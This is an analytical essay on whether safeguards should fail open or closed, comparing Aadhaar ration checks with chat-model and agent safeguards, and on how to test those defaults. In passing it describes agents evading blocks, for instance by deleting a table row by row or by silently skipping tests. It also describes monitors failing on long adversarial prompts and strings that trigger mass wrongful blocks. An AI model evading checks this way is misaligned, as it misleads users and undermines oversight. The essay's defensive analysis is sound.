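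Complaints are a poor measure of who is being wrongly refused. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 10 of 1,000 well-off people and 40 of 1,000 poor people. If half of the well-off people wrongly refused complain, but only one in twenty of the poor people do, officials receive five complaints from the first group and two from the second. They could conclude that the check works better for the poor, although it wrongly refuses them four times as often.

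Chat models may have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic reversed its hidden safeguard within a day because prominent researchers objected in public. A nurse who asks about a drug dose and gets a refusal has no such public platform, and may not know that rewording the question often helps.

### Are refusals noticed quickly?

Saltzer's case for refusing by default depends on mistaken refusals being noticed quickly by someone who can fix them. When a ration shop turns someone away, that person and the dealer both know at once, but the state's sales records show only that the household bought nothing, as they would if no one had come. Under reconciliation, officials treated the uncollected grain as surplus stock that the dealer still held.

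Uncollected grain can still be a useful warning. In Andhra Pradesh, officials found that 22% of beneficiaries had not taken their ration in May 2015. According to the dissent, this prompted the state to commission the audit that traced many of the exclusions to fingerprint mismatches. The records didn't show why people had not collected their grain, and some may have moved away or not wanted it that month, so investigators had to visit shops and ask.

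Officials can also mistake refusals for success, which gives them little reason to look for errors. The economist Reetika Khera, whom Chandrachud quotes, complains that the government counted any fall in welfare spending as "savings", even when genuine beneficiaries had lost their payments. In Rajasthan, officials recorded living pensioners as dead and presented the unspent money as a saving due to Aadhaar.

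Chat developers usually have much better records. They can log the text of each blocked request and have staff read a sample. But the log doesn't show which blocks were mistakes, and staff may not be able to tell a toxicologist's request from a poisoner's. The log also doesn't show what happened next, so a user who gives up after one refusal looks the same whether their purpose was legitimate or malicious.

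A halted agent is probably the easiest case to notice because someone is usually waiting for the work. If it stops overnight, its user finds out in the morning. A blocked action is harder to notice if the agent carries on. Suppose a safeguard stops an agent from installing a testing tool, and the agent finishes the program without running the tests. The user sees a completed task and may not learn about the block until the program fails.

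There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly people discover wrongful blocks on chat models or agents, so this comparison is based on how the systems work. It suggests that Saltzer's premise is often true for agents, partly true for chat models, and true at ration shops only for the people at the counter. Where the premise is false, refusing by default needs another justification.

### Minimizing expected cost

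The cost rule used so far depends on an argument about what a default is for:

1. Any default will sometimes be wrong, and each error harms someone.
2. These harms can all go on one scale.
3. The best default is the one with the lowest expected total.

Therefore, a safeguard should fail open when that does less expected harm than failing closed, and fail closed otherwise.

Under premises 2 and 3, small benefits to many people can outweigh a severe loss to a few. Suppose a fingerprint check saves a million taxpayers 10 rupees each but deprives 10,000 families of their food for the month, grain worth 900 rupees per family. The check counts as a net benefit because the savings total 10 million rupees and the losses total 9 million.

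A defender of the rule can argue that a rupee matters more to a hungry family than to a taxpayer. If it matters just 1.2 times as much, the families' loss counts as 10.8 million and the check is no longer worthwhile. This is a good reply to the example, and anyone using the rule should weight losses this way. But if the saving rises to 11 rupees per taxpayer, the check is worthwhile again. No finite weight will satisfy someone who thinks a family's food should never be traded for small savings, however many people receive them.

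### Precaution against irreversible loss

Anthropic's case for blocking almost all biology requests at launch relied partly on how bad a single miss could be. In general form, the argument is:

1. Some losses are permanent, and nothing can compensate for them.
2. Sometimes nobody can estimate the chance of such a loss well enough to dismiss it.
3. In that situation, it is worth accepting considerable costs to prevent the loss.
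4. Blocking prevents it.

Therefore, the safeguard should fail closed.

Premise 4 leaves out the permanent losses that blocking can cause. A missed meal can't be undone either, and it may kill a starving person. Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018) recounts the death of the 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand and adds that her case revealed that many ration shops were denying people subsidized food to try to comply with Aadhaar. If precaution forbids any default that might cause a permanent loss, it forbids both failing open and failing closed. Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

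The precautionary argument can work if it compares the worst outcomes on each side. An engineered pathogen could kill a great many people, while a student whose biology question goes unanswered for an hour can look it up. Precaution then favors blocking, at least during a short outage. A block that lasts for months may delay medical research, which could also lead to deaths. At a ration shop, failing open loses grain that the state can buy again, while failing closed may leave someone to starve, so precaution favors failing open there. Precaution supports whichever default avoids the worst permanent loss, and people who cite it in favor of blocking still have to show that blocking does this.

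### Entitlement and the burden of proof

A ration is a legal right, so the state arguably needs a reason to withhold it:

1. The customer has a right to the ration.
2. Anyone who withholds something a person has a right to must be able to justify it.
3. A dead network is no evidence that the customer isn't entitled to the grain, and a failed scan is weak evidence.

Therefore, the shop should hand over the grain unless someone can show that the customer isn't entitled to it.

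Premise 1 assumes what the check is meant to establish. The widow has a right to her ration, but the person at the counter may not be the widow. If a stranger takes her grain, the shop has violated her right by being too trusting.

However, the dealer can check identity without fingerprints, by looking at the ration card and a photograph or asking a neighbor who knows the widow. If a stranger still takes the grain, the state can give her another ration. Placing the burden of proof on the state doesn't require shops to serve everyone who asks, but it does mean they can't turn someone away only because the machine failed to confirm who they are.

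The argument applies much less to chat models. A subscriber may have a contractual claim to some service, but few people would say that everyone has a right to have a particular company explain how a toxin works.

Requiring anyone who interferes with a right to justify doing so tends to favor blocking an agent's actions. The owner of an online shop has a right to keep the orders in its database, so an agent shouldn't delete them unless it can show that the owner agreed. The same reasoning counts against an agent locking out an administrator, since the agent has no right to remove the administrator's access.

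### Choosing the error that can be undone

A designer can also accept that mistakes are unavoidable and choose the kind that people can put right:

1. Whichever default the system uses, it will make some mistakes.
2. Other things being equal, a mistake does less harm if somebody can undo it.

Therefore, if only one default's mistakes can be undone, the system should use that default.

Precaution concerns disasters, whereas this argument also covers everyday errors, such as an agent renaming the wrong file. It often favors blocking, because a chat user who is refused can ask again later, but a developer can't take back an answer that somebody has already read.

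People often call an error reversible because somebody could reverse it with some effort, even if nobody does. Officials in Jharkhand could have restored a wrongly cancelled ration card, but many households didn't know theirs had been cancelled.

The best response is to judge reversibility by how many people actually recover their losses and how long they wait. A block is mostly reversible if nine in ten wrongly refused households get their grain within a week, but not if only one in ten does, whatever the rules allow. Officials can also change which errors are reversible. Suppose a shop hands over grain during an outage and an audit later finds that some of the sales were false. If the state recovers the loss by shrinking the dealer's next delivery, customers get less grain, as they did under reconciliation. Deducting the loss from the dealer's commission avoids this.

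### Where the four arguments conflict

An outage could mean that the ration shop loses its network, the chat model's biology classifier crashes, or an agent's monitor goes down just as the agent is about to delete the online shop's old table of orders.

| | Ration shop | Chat model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Allow, unless dealers can cause outages | Block biology requests if a miss could be catastrophic | Allow most actions, but probably hold the deletion |
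| Precaution | Allow | Block biology requests | Hold the deletion |
| Entitlement | Allow, with other proof of identity | No clear answer | Hold the deletion until the owner agrees |
| Reversibility | Allow, and record the sale | Block biology requests | Hold the deletion, but let the agent keep copying |

The arguments mostly support the same default within each column, but different defaults in different columns. Someone who accepts any of them should therefore be suspicious of a general rule that safeguards must fail closed or must fail open.

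The justifications can give different answers in harder cases, such as a fingerprint mismatch. Under the earlier assumptions, fraud is slightly more likely than not after a mismatch, so a comparison of expected costs could favor either giving out the grain or refusing it. A state that cared only about the total cost could therefore reasonably block these sales with no backup. Precaution still favors giving out the grain, because some of the people refused may be close to starving. Entitlement requires the shop to offer another way of proving identity before it refuses.

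The arguments conflict differently when a security analyst asks a chat model to explain an exploit during an attack. Precaution gives little guidance, since refusing a defender and helping an attacker can both cause permanent damage. Reversibility favors refusal in an ordinary week, but not while an intruder is deleting files. Entitlement favors helping the analyst, but only if the analyst can prove that they are protecting their own company's systems. Checking identity in advance avoids having to choose between these arguments.

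An owner might press the stop button while an agent is halfway through moving a batch of orders. The owner is entitled to an immediate stop because it is their system, but letting the agent take another ten seconds to finish the batch and release its locks may lower the expected harm. The owner presumably wants both control and a working database, so the agent's designers should decide beforehand what the button does.

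### The 2018 Aadhaar judgment

In September 2018, India's Supreme Court had to weigh exclusion against leakage when it ruled in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* on whether the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. Four of the five judges upheld the requirement. Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for the majority, reasoned largely from total benefit, while Justice Chandrachud reasoned from entitlement in his dissent.

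The Aadhaar authority claimed that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate. The people challenging the law replied that more than 1.1 billion people had enrolled, so even a failure rate of 0.232% would affect about 2.76 million. (The two percentages don't quite add up to 100, and the judgment uses both.)

The majority upheld the requirement despite these failures, partly because the law did not specify that people who failed the check would lose the benefit, and the government argued that they could prove their identity in other ways. The majority also reasoned that the studies of exclusion were disputed and untested in court. Its main reason was that the law was meant to stop leakage and bring benefits to millions of deserving people. It thought that abandoning Aadhaar because of a 0.232% failure rate would make the other 99.76% suffer.

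That last step is weak. Households had collected rations with paper cards for years, so if the fingerprint requirement had ended, 99.76% of them would have kept their food and lost only whatever protection against theft the check gave them. The accuracy figure is also a poor guide to exclusion, since it leaves out network failures and missing links. Even failed checks alone were much more common in practice, affecting 2.5% of cards in Andhra Pradesh in December 2017, about ten times the rate the majority used.

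The majority kept the check but insisted that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because their fingerprints had changed or been damaged. It asked the government for rules that would let such people identify themselves by other means, in effect a manual override.

Justice Ashok Bhushan, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had no material showing that more people failed to receive benefits after the law. The Jharkhand trial by Muralidharan and colleagues later provided such evidence, though the reforms it studied began shortly before most of the law took effect. In 2018 the lack of a good study helped the government, since the majority called exclusion an "unproven plea".

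In his dissent, Chandrachud put the burden on the government to prove that it could not have delivered food and other benefits by means less damaging to privacy and dignity. He found that it had not done so. He would have struck down the whole law and barred any use of the existing data for a year. The government would then have had to destroy the data unless parliament had passed a new law that met his objections.

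Chandrachud held that no failure rate is acceptable where food is concerned. This makes more sense as a rule that the household still gets its grain after a failure than as a literal standard, which no system could meet, since mistakes happen even with paper cards and honest clerks. The government had already described a way to do this. In December 2017, the Cabinet Secretariat told departments that where online checks weren't feasible, they could provide a benefit to anyone who had an Aadhaar number, record it in a register, and audit the register periodically. It also suggested iris scanners and coupons that work offline. Chandrachud objected that the government should have prepared all this before it made the checks compulsory.

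The dissent's figures also have problems. It quotes authentication failure rates of 49% for Jharkhand, 37% for Rajasthan and 6% for Gujarat, as estimated in a government survey. Someone who fails one attempt may succeed on the next, so 49% greatly overstates the share of people who went without food. The judges relied on failure rates that differed by a factor of about two hundred, and neither rate measured how many households lost their rations.

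The majority and Chandrachud both wanted people to have another way to prove who they were, but they disagreed about who should bear the risk until it worked. The majority let the checks continue while the government improved them, which left the risk with anyone whose fingerprints failed. Chandrachud would have stopped the program, leaving the risk with the government and, if leakage rose again, with the households that dealers stole from. For food, his allocation seems better, because the government can absorb a few months of extra losses far more easily than a hungry family can. That supports suspending the compulsory check until a backup works, but it doesn't require striking down the whole law, which Chandrachud would have done for several other reasons.

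### Rules for stopping AI systems

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. By that standard, an agent that halted with half the online shop's orders moved would not have stopped properly.

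Article 15 is looser. It requires these systems to be robust and lets developers achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but it doesn't specify whether "fail-safe" means blocking or allowing. Given the term's history, two developers could adopt opposite defaults and both call them fail-safe.

The Act as passed set starting dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The requirements might not cover a fingerprint check like Jharkhand's, even in Europe, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person's claimed identity. They could still apply if the check were part of a system for granting or refusing public benefits.

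Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) presents it as a sign of growing industry concern about controlling future AI. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

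Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct says a model must fail a task rather than work around its rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rule is a kind of fail-closed default for agents. Reversibility supports it, because a person can usually assign a failed task again but may not be able to undo what an agent did after evading a restriction.

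The difficult part is deciding what counts as a workaround. Suppose a safeguard stops an agent from deleting the old table of orders. Emptying the table one row at a time would plainly evade the rule, but the agent could leave the table in place, finish the rest of the move and ask the owner about the deletion. An agent that gave up at every block would be safe in one sense but much less useful on long tasks. Failing the task can also do damage if the agent leaves the orders locked, so the rule works best alongside something like the EU's requirement of a safe state.

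### Simeon Campos's proposal

Simeon Campos, the cofounder who posts on LessWrong as simeon_c, draws almost the opposite lesson from his company's lockout. He would remove most cybersecurity safeguards but keep the biology classifiers, and his case for the first part depends on four claims:

1. Highly skilled attackers already get around the safeguards.
2. Removing them would help unskilled attackers, but it would also help companies to improve their defenses sooner.
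3. The safeguards make models hostile to legitimate users whose work comes near a forbidden subject.
4. This hostility may be more dangerous than the additional cyberattacks.

Campos supports premise 1 by pointing to recent major attacks whose perpetrators got past the safeguards and used Claude Code. These attacks show that the safeguards miss some attackers, but not how many unskilled people they stop, and the attacks they prevent never make the news.

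Premise 2 may well be right in the long run, since companies are typically much more law-abiding than the people who would attack them. But in the short run, an attacker can use a new ability the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need months to find and repair its vulnerable machines. Campos would combine the change with a large effort to spread defensive tools, but the slowest organizations would still be exposed in the meantime. Giving vetted defenders access first would provide much of the same benefit with less of this risk, although it would leave out defenders who haven't applied.

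The main evidence for premise 3 is the lockout, which has other plausible explanations. Premise 4 compares two quantities that nobody has measured. Campos acknowledges that the decision needs experimental evidence and that the best policy probably lies between the extremes. He proposes three experiments but reports no results.

One experiment would test whether classifiers outside a model also contribute to the hostility. Researchers would take models with different amounts of safety training, combine each with filters ranging from none to very strict, and compare how they behave. Campos weakly suspects that filters alone could be enough to cause hostility, because a filter that ends an agent's run threatens the agent's existence. This seems doubtful for a model that has never encountered the filter, since an outside program can affect the model's behavior only through its training or what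 it reads during the task. If he is right, keeping the biology classifiers, as he plans to do, would preserve the hostility in biology.

To test whether closed models are behind more than half of serious cyberattacks, Campos suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI could each count the attacks that used its own models and double the result. Another flaw in this test is that doubling works only if the two companies' models are used in similar numbers of attacks. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 30 used Anthropic's models, 5 used OpenAI's and the rest used open ones. The true figure for closed models is 35%, but Anthropic would estimate 60% and OpenAI 10%, so they would reach opposite conclusions about whether it is more than half.

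Campos gives no separate argument for treating biology differently, but the arguments from expected cost and precaution both support doing so. A company can often repair vulnerable software within days and restore lost files from a backup, but nobody can do the equivalent for a population exposed to a new pathogen. This difference justifies a stricter default for biology than for most cybersecurity work. The case for a stricter default is weaker when biology is compared with attacks on hospitals or power grids, where a miss can also kill people.

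## How can a default be tested before and after release?

Many operators don't know what their default is. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) describes a common failure in which a chat product refuses every request for forty minutes although its main model is healthy. The safety classifier times out, other code turns the timeout into a general error, and the error handler returns a refusal. An engineer has made the product fail closed without realizing there was a decision to make.

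Reading the code may not reveal the default either. Gemini CLI contained two guards that would have blocked actions after an error, but no error ever reached them. A more reliable method is to break the safeguard on purpose and record what the whole system does.

### Breaking the safeguard on purpose

Netflix engineers call this approach chaos engineering. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, explain it with the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

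1. Choose a measure of normal operation, such as the number of videos that viewers start each second.
2. Predict that this number will stay the same if the bookmark service fails.
3. Take a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups, and make every bookmark request fail for one group.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

If a safeguard fails open, users keep getting answers, so the number of completed requests looks normal. Testers should therefore also send requests that the safeguard normally blocks, altered to be harmless, and count how many get through.

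Different faults can trigger different defaults, so it is worth trying several.

| What testers do to the safeguard | What they may find out |
|---|---|
| Switch it off | Whether requests pass, and whether anyone gets an alert |
| Delay its replies | How long users wait, and what happens when the time runs out |
| Return an empty or garbled verdict | Whether other code reads it as approval |
| Break it for a few minutes at a time | Whether staff can recognize the fault |
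| Send several times the usual traffic | Whether it runs out of capacity before the main model does |

One fault can also have different effects in different parts of a system. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the company was running two versions of its traffic software when a faulty bot-detection file arrived. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real people. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Testing the classifier alone would have missed most of these effects.

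The fault was also intermittent at first, because Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and some copies were good. These brief recoveries led staff to suspect an attack. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests AI agents with intermittent, temporary and permanent faults based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. The test software sits between the agent and its tools, so nobody has to modify the agent, and it labels the fake responses.

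Releasing a change gradually won't reveal a bad default if nothing triggers it during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of a worldwide outage in June 2025. Google had introduced new code region by region for a service that checks requests against quotas and policies, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout. It ran later, when a policy with blank fields arrived, and the service crashed everywhere. Ventrata's status page reproduces Google's list of promised repairs, which include making the check fail open and improving tests of how the code handles errors.

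Testers should also try every route into the system. API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, states in its documentation that its safeguards don't check uploaded or downloaded files, even if the customer has set the safeguards to fail closed. The usage records don't show that these files went unchecked.

The alarms need testing too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates, in which 67 automated checks had been running empty commands for months. Wu now deliberately breaks things to confirm that each check fires. People, rather than tests or monitoring, discovered about 70% of the silent failures in the study. Wu counted only incidents that the automated checks had missed for a time, so this figure doesn't measure how many failures such checks usually catch. The study does show that a safeguard can be broken while thousands of tests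 pass.

### Defaults that come from timeouts and retries

A timeout is the longest a program will wait for a reply. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout so that only that share of normal replies would take longer. At that rate, an agent that needs 1,000 checks would have a 63% chance of at least one false timeout, so the default would apply at least once in most tasks of that length, even without an outage.

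Retrying helps if the delays are random, since two false timeouts in a row would happen only once in a million checks. If the safeguard is slow because it is overloaded, retries add to the load. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers of software that each try three times, so a failing database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. A busy safeguard in that position could stop answering, and every request would get the default. Amazon's remedies include retrying at only one layer, waiting longer after each failure, and adding a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once.

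Tests need realistic traffic. tianpan.co notes that operators often give a safeguard only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it can be the first part to fail when traffic surges. Even a test at full load can miss a problem that appears only when many machines fail together. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an example from about 2001, when the company's web servers looked up shipping times in local caches and queried a central database if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. The extra queries locked up the database, which took down the website and stopped fulfillment centers worldwide. Amazon now prefers to use any backup method regularly, so that staff know it works.

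Timeouts can also affect attacks more than honest requests. Some monitors are models that reason in writing before giving a score, and they return no valid score if they reach their length limit first. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 as a monitor. The model needed a limit of 46 tokens (words or parts of words) to score half the harmless prompts, and 117 tokens to score half the adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts may have needed more because they were longer, not because they were harmful, but an attacker can write long prompts.

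If a monitor fails more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones, that can change which default does less harm, as with browsers' unanswered certificate queries. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor returns no score for 2% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones. About 1 unscored request in 330 is then harmful. If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block unscored requests, even if it fails open in ordinary outages. Testers can check for this by comparing how often the monitor returns no score for known attacks and for ordinary requests.

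### Running a new safeguard silently

In a silent trial, a new safeguard evaluates real requests, but nobody acts on its verdicts. Hospitals test medical AI this way. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes how staff log the AI's outputs without using them in patients' care, then later compare them with what happened to the patients.

Anthropic ran a silent trial of a new classifier system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of queries would have been wrongly blocked. An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used a random sample of 5,000 conversations and found that classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.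 With so few cases, the true increase could easily have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. A month of full traffic gives a much more precise figure.

If the old safeguard keeps running beside the new one, reviewers can compare them by reading only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose they give different verdicts on 100 of 10,000 requests:

| | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new safeguard blocks | 50 | 20 |
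| Only the old safeguard blocks | 28 | 2 |

The new safeguard wrongly blocks 22 more cases and misses 18 fewer. The other 9,900 cases don't affect this comparison, because both safeguards are right or both are wrong on each of them, but reviewers need those cases to count the errors the safeguards share.

A silent trial refuses no one, so it can't show whether users would reword a request or give up after a refusal, or whether attackers would change their methods. The way silent trials are run also varies widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a review of silent trials in healthcare found no formal guidance for them.

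Operators can move from a silent trial to full enforcement in stages. TrueFoundry, whose software applies safeguards to AI traffic, advises customers to log a safeguard's verdicts first, then enforce them but let requests through if the safeguard itself breaks. Customers can then see how often it breaks before deciding whether it should fail closed.

### Random reviews and people who gave up

After release, reviewers should regularly read random samples of both blocked and allowed requests. They shouldn't be told which requests were blocked, because people who know a request was blocked may look for a reason to agree.

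Reviewing equal numbers of blocked and allowed requests won't measure wrongful blocks and misses equally well. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers read 200 blocked and 200 allowed ones. If 120 of the blocked requests were legitimate, the filter probably made about 600 wrongful blocks. If none of the allowed requests were harmful, the filter could still have missed nearly 1,500 harmful requests among the other 98,800. Reviewers can improve the estimate by reading more of the allowed requests that scored just below the threshold, and giving each of these less weight in the total to keep the estimate unbiased.

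Operators also need to track the share of requests blocked over time. According to tianpan.co, this share can shift overnight when a supplier updates its safeguard, even if the customer has changed nothing.

Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling because, according to tianpan.co, blocked users rarely report the problem. They reword the request, retry or leave instead. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

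Counting only completed transactions also underestimates wrongful blocks. A user who gets an answer on the third try counts as a success, and one who leaves after the first refusal isn't counted. An operator can follow up a random sample of blocked people and a similar sample of people who weren't blocked. If 30% of the blocked group and 10% of the others haven't returned after a month, blocking may have driven away about 20% of the people it affected. The operator would then need to contact some of those who left to find out whether they were wrongly blocked, since the safeguard has succeeded if a malicious user leaves.

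### Randomized rollouts

Suppose a chat developer introduces a stricter filter in September and refusals rise. The filter may have caused the rise, but students have also just returned to school and may be asking different questions. If a random half of users keep the old filter, both groups contain returning students, and the difference in their refusal rates shows the filter's effect.

The Jharkhand trial is a good model because Muralidharan and colleagues chose by lottery which areas would start early, matched household surveys to official records of grain shipments, and reported separately on households without a linked Aadhaar number. A chat developer could likewise compare its logs with a survey that asks users whether they got the help they needed and where else they looked for it.

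A randomized test should usually assign whole users or companies to each version of the filter, rather than single requests. If each request were assigned separately, a user refused by the new filter could try again and get the old one, which would make the new filter look less harmful than it is.

The developer should also decide beforehand which groups to examine. Suppose nurses are 1% of users, and the filter raises the share of nurses who give up from 5% to 25% but doesn't affect other users. The overall share then rises only from 5% to 5.2%. A trial large enough to detect the average effect may still have too few nurses to measure the effect on them, so the developer may need to recruit more.

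### What a clean record can show

The worst misses are often too rare to appear in a trial. Suppose a safeguard has a miss rate of p, and testers send it n independent harmful requests. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a miss, testers can say only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 trials without a miss.

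*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applies this rule, taken from the statistician James Hanley, to keyhole surgery. Several published series of operations reported no injuries to major blood vessels that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The rule is easy to misuse. Testers can measure a miss rate only with harmful requests. If 1 ordinary request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no harmful requests, in which case a safeguard that allowed everything would pass. The trials must also be independent. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by changing a few words in 30 originals, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and with no misses in 30 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is still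 about 10%.

Even independent trials aren't enough to test a safeguard against an adversary who adapts, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose 1 wording in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. The safeguard has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without a miss. An attacker who tries 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and share it with others. The miss rate for that attack is then close to 100%, although the safeguard hasn't changed.

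Measuring how much effort a skilled attacker needs is more useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers hired to test the new system found high-risk vulnerabilities at a rate about 43% lower than in an earlier version. They still found some, so the result is evidence that attacks became harder, but it doesn't establish a limit on how many will succeed.

Attackers can also cause wrongful blocks deliberately. tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the requests that contained them. Someone who slipped such a string into a company's shared prompt template could shut out nearly all its users. A low rate of wrongful blocks in a silent trial doesn't show that a safeguard can withstand this attack.

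### A test plan for a payment check

Suppose the online shop lets an agent pay its suppliers, and a safeguard compares each payment with the invoice before the bank receives it. The shop makes 10,000 payments a month to 2,000 suppliers. A bad payment, such as one to a fraudster, costs $4,000 on average, and holding a good one costs $2 in staff time and late fees. Past audits suggest that 1 payment in 1,000 is bad.

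On these figures, an unchecked payment costs about $4 on average and a held one about $2. The safeguard should therefore fail closed at first, holding payments in a queue from which two members of the finance team can release them. The two defaults would cost the same if 1 payment in 2,000 were bad, so evidence of a lower rate could reverse this choice.

Before release, testers connect a copy of the system to a fake bank. They switch the safeguard off, delay it, garble its verdicts and send five times the month-end load. For each fault they record whether any payment went out, whether it went out twice, and how soon somebody got an alert. They check for double payments because, as Amazon points out, a timeout doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the connection breaks just after the bank accepts a payment, the agent may send it again. Each payment needs a unique number so that the bank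 can ignore the repeat. Testers also pose as suppliers and try to cause an outage, for example by sending a 400-page invoice.

The safeguard then runs silently for a month while finance staff approve payments as before. Suppose it would have blocked 150 of the 10,000 payments, and reviewers find that 6 of those were bad. They also closely examine a random 3,000 of the 9,850 payments it would have allowed and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, there could still be about 10 bad payments among the 9,850, so the safeguard may have caught every bad payment or only 6 of 16. The testers therefore add 300 varied fake invoices. If the safeguard catches them all, its miss rate is probably below 1%, at least for those kinds of fraud.

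The shop then randomly picks 1,000 of its 2,000 suppliers. For two months, the safeguard decides on payments to those suppliers, while the rest stay on the old process. The main measure is the share of payments that arrive late, which is normally 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, the trial needs about 6,700 payments in each group if the payments are independent. Payments to the same supplier tend to be late together, so the shop might plan for 45% more, or about 9,800. Each group receives 10,000 payments in two months.

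New suppliers are probably most at risk of wrongful blocks, because the safeguard has no history to compare their invoices with. If they receive a tenth of the payments, the trial can reliably detect a rise from 4% among them only if it reaches about 7.5%, so the shop should run the trial longer for new suppliers. Staff also phone a random sample of suppliers in both groups and compare what they say they are owed with the bank's records. The calls should find some suppliers who have given up chasing a small invoice.

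The override should be tested with a drill. A manager switches off the safeguard without warning while 20 urgent payments are in the queue, including two fakes with altered bank details. The finance team passes if it stops both fakes and releases the other 18 payments before the bank closes. The manager later repeats the drill with the usual sign-in system off as well. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to the control panel because the login page depended on a service that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of its staff practiced using such emergency routes on April 7, 2026. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because of flaws in the procedures for undoing a change, which staff had never tested.

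The shop should write down which results would reverse the default before it collects any data.

| Result | Default during an outage |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the shop can cause an outage | Hold payments until that is fixed |
| Reviewers examine 6,000 random payments and find none bad | Allow |
| They find one bad payment | Hold, unless they reach about 9,500 without finding another |
| Holding a payment turns out to cost $10, and 1 in 1,000 is bad | Allow |

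The last three rows assume that nobody outside can cause an outage. The 6 bad payments in the silent month suggest that the share of bad payments is above 1 in 2,000, so the shop should keep holding payments unless the drill or the lottery shows that holds cost much more than $2. Even if it switches to allowing payments, it could still hold those to bank accounts it has never paid, since a fraudster posing as a supplier usually needs the money sent to a new account.
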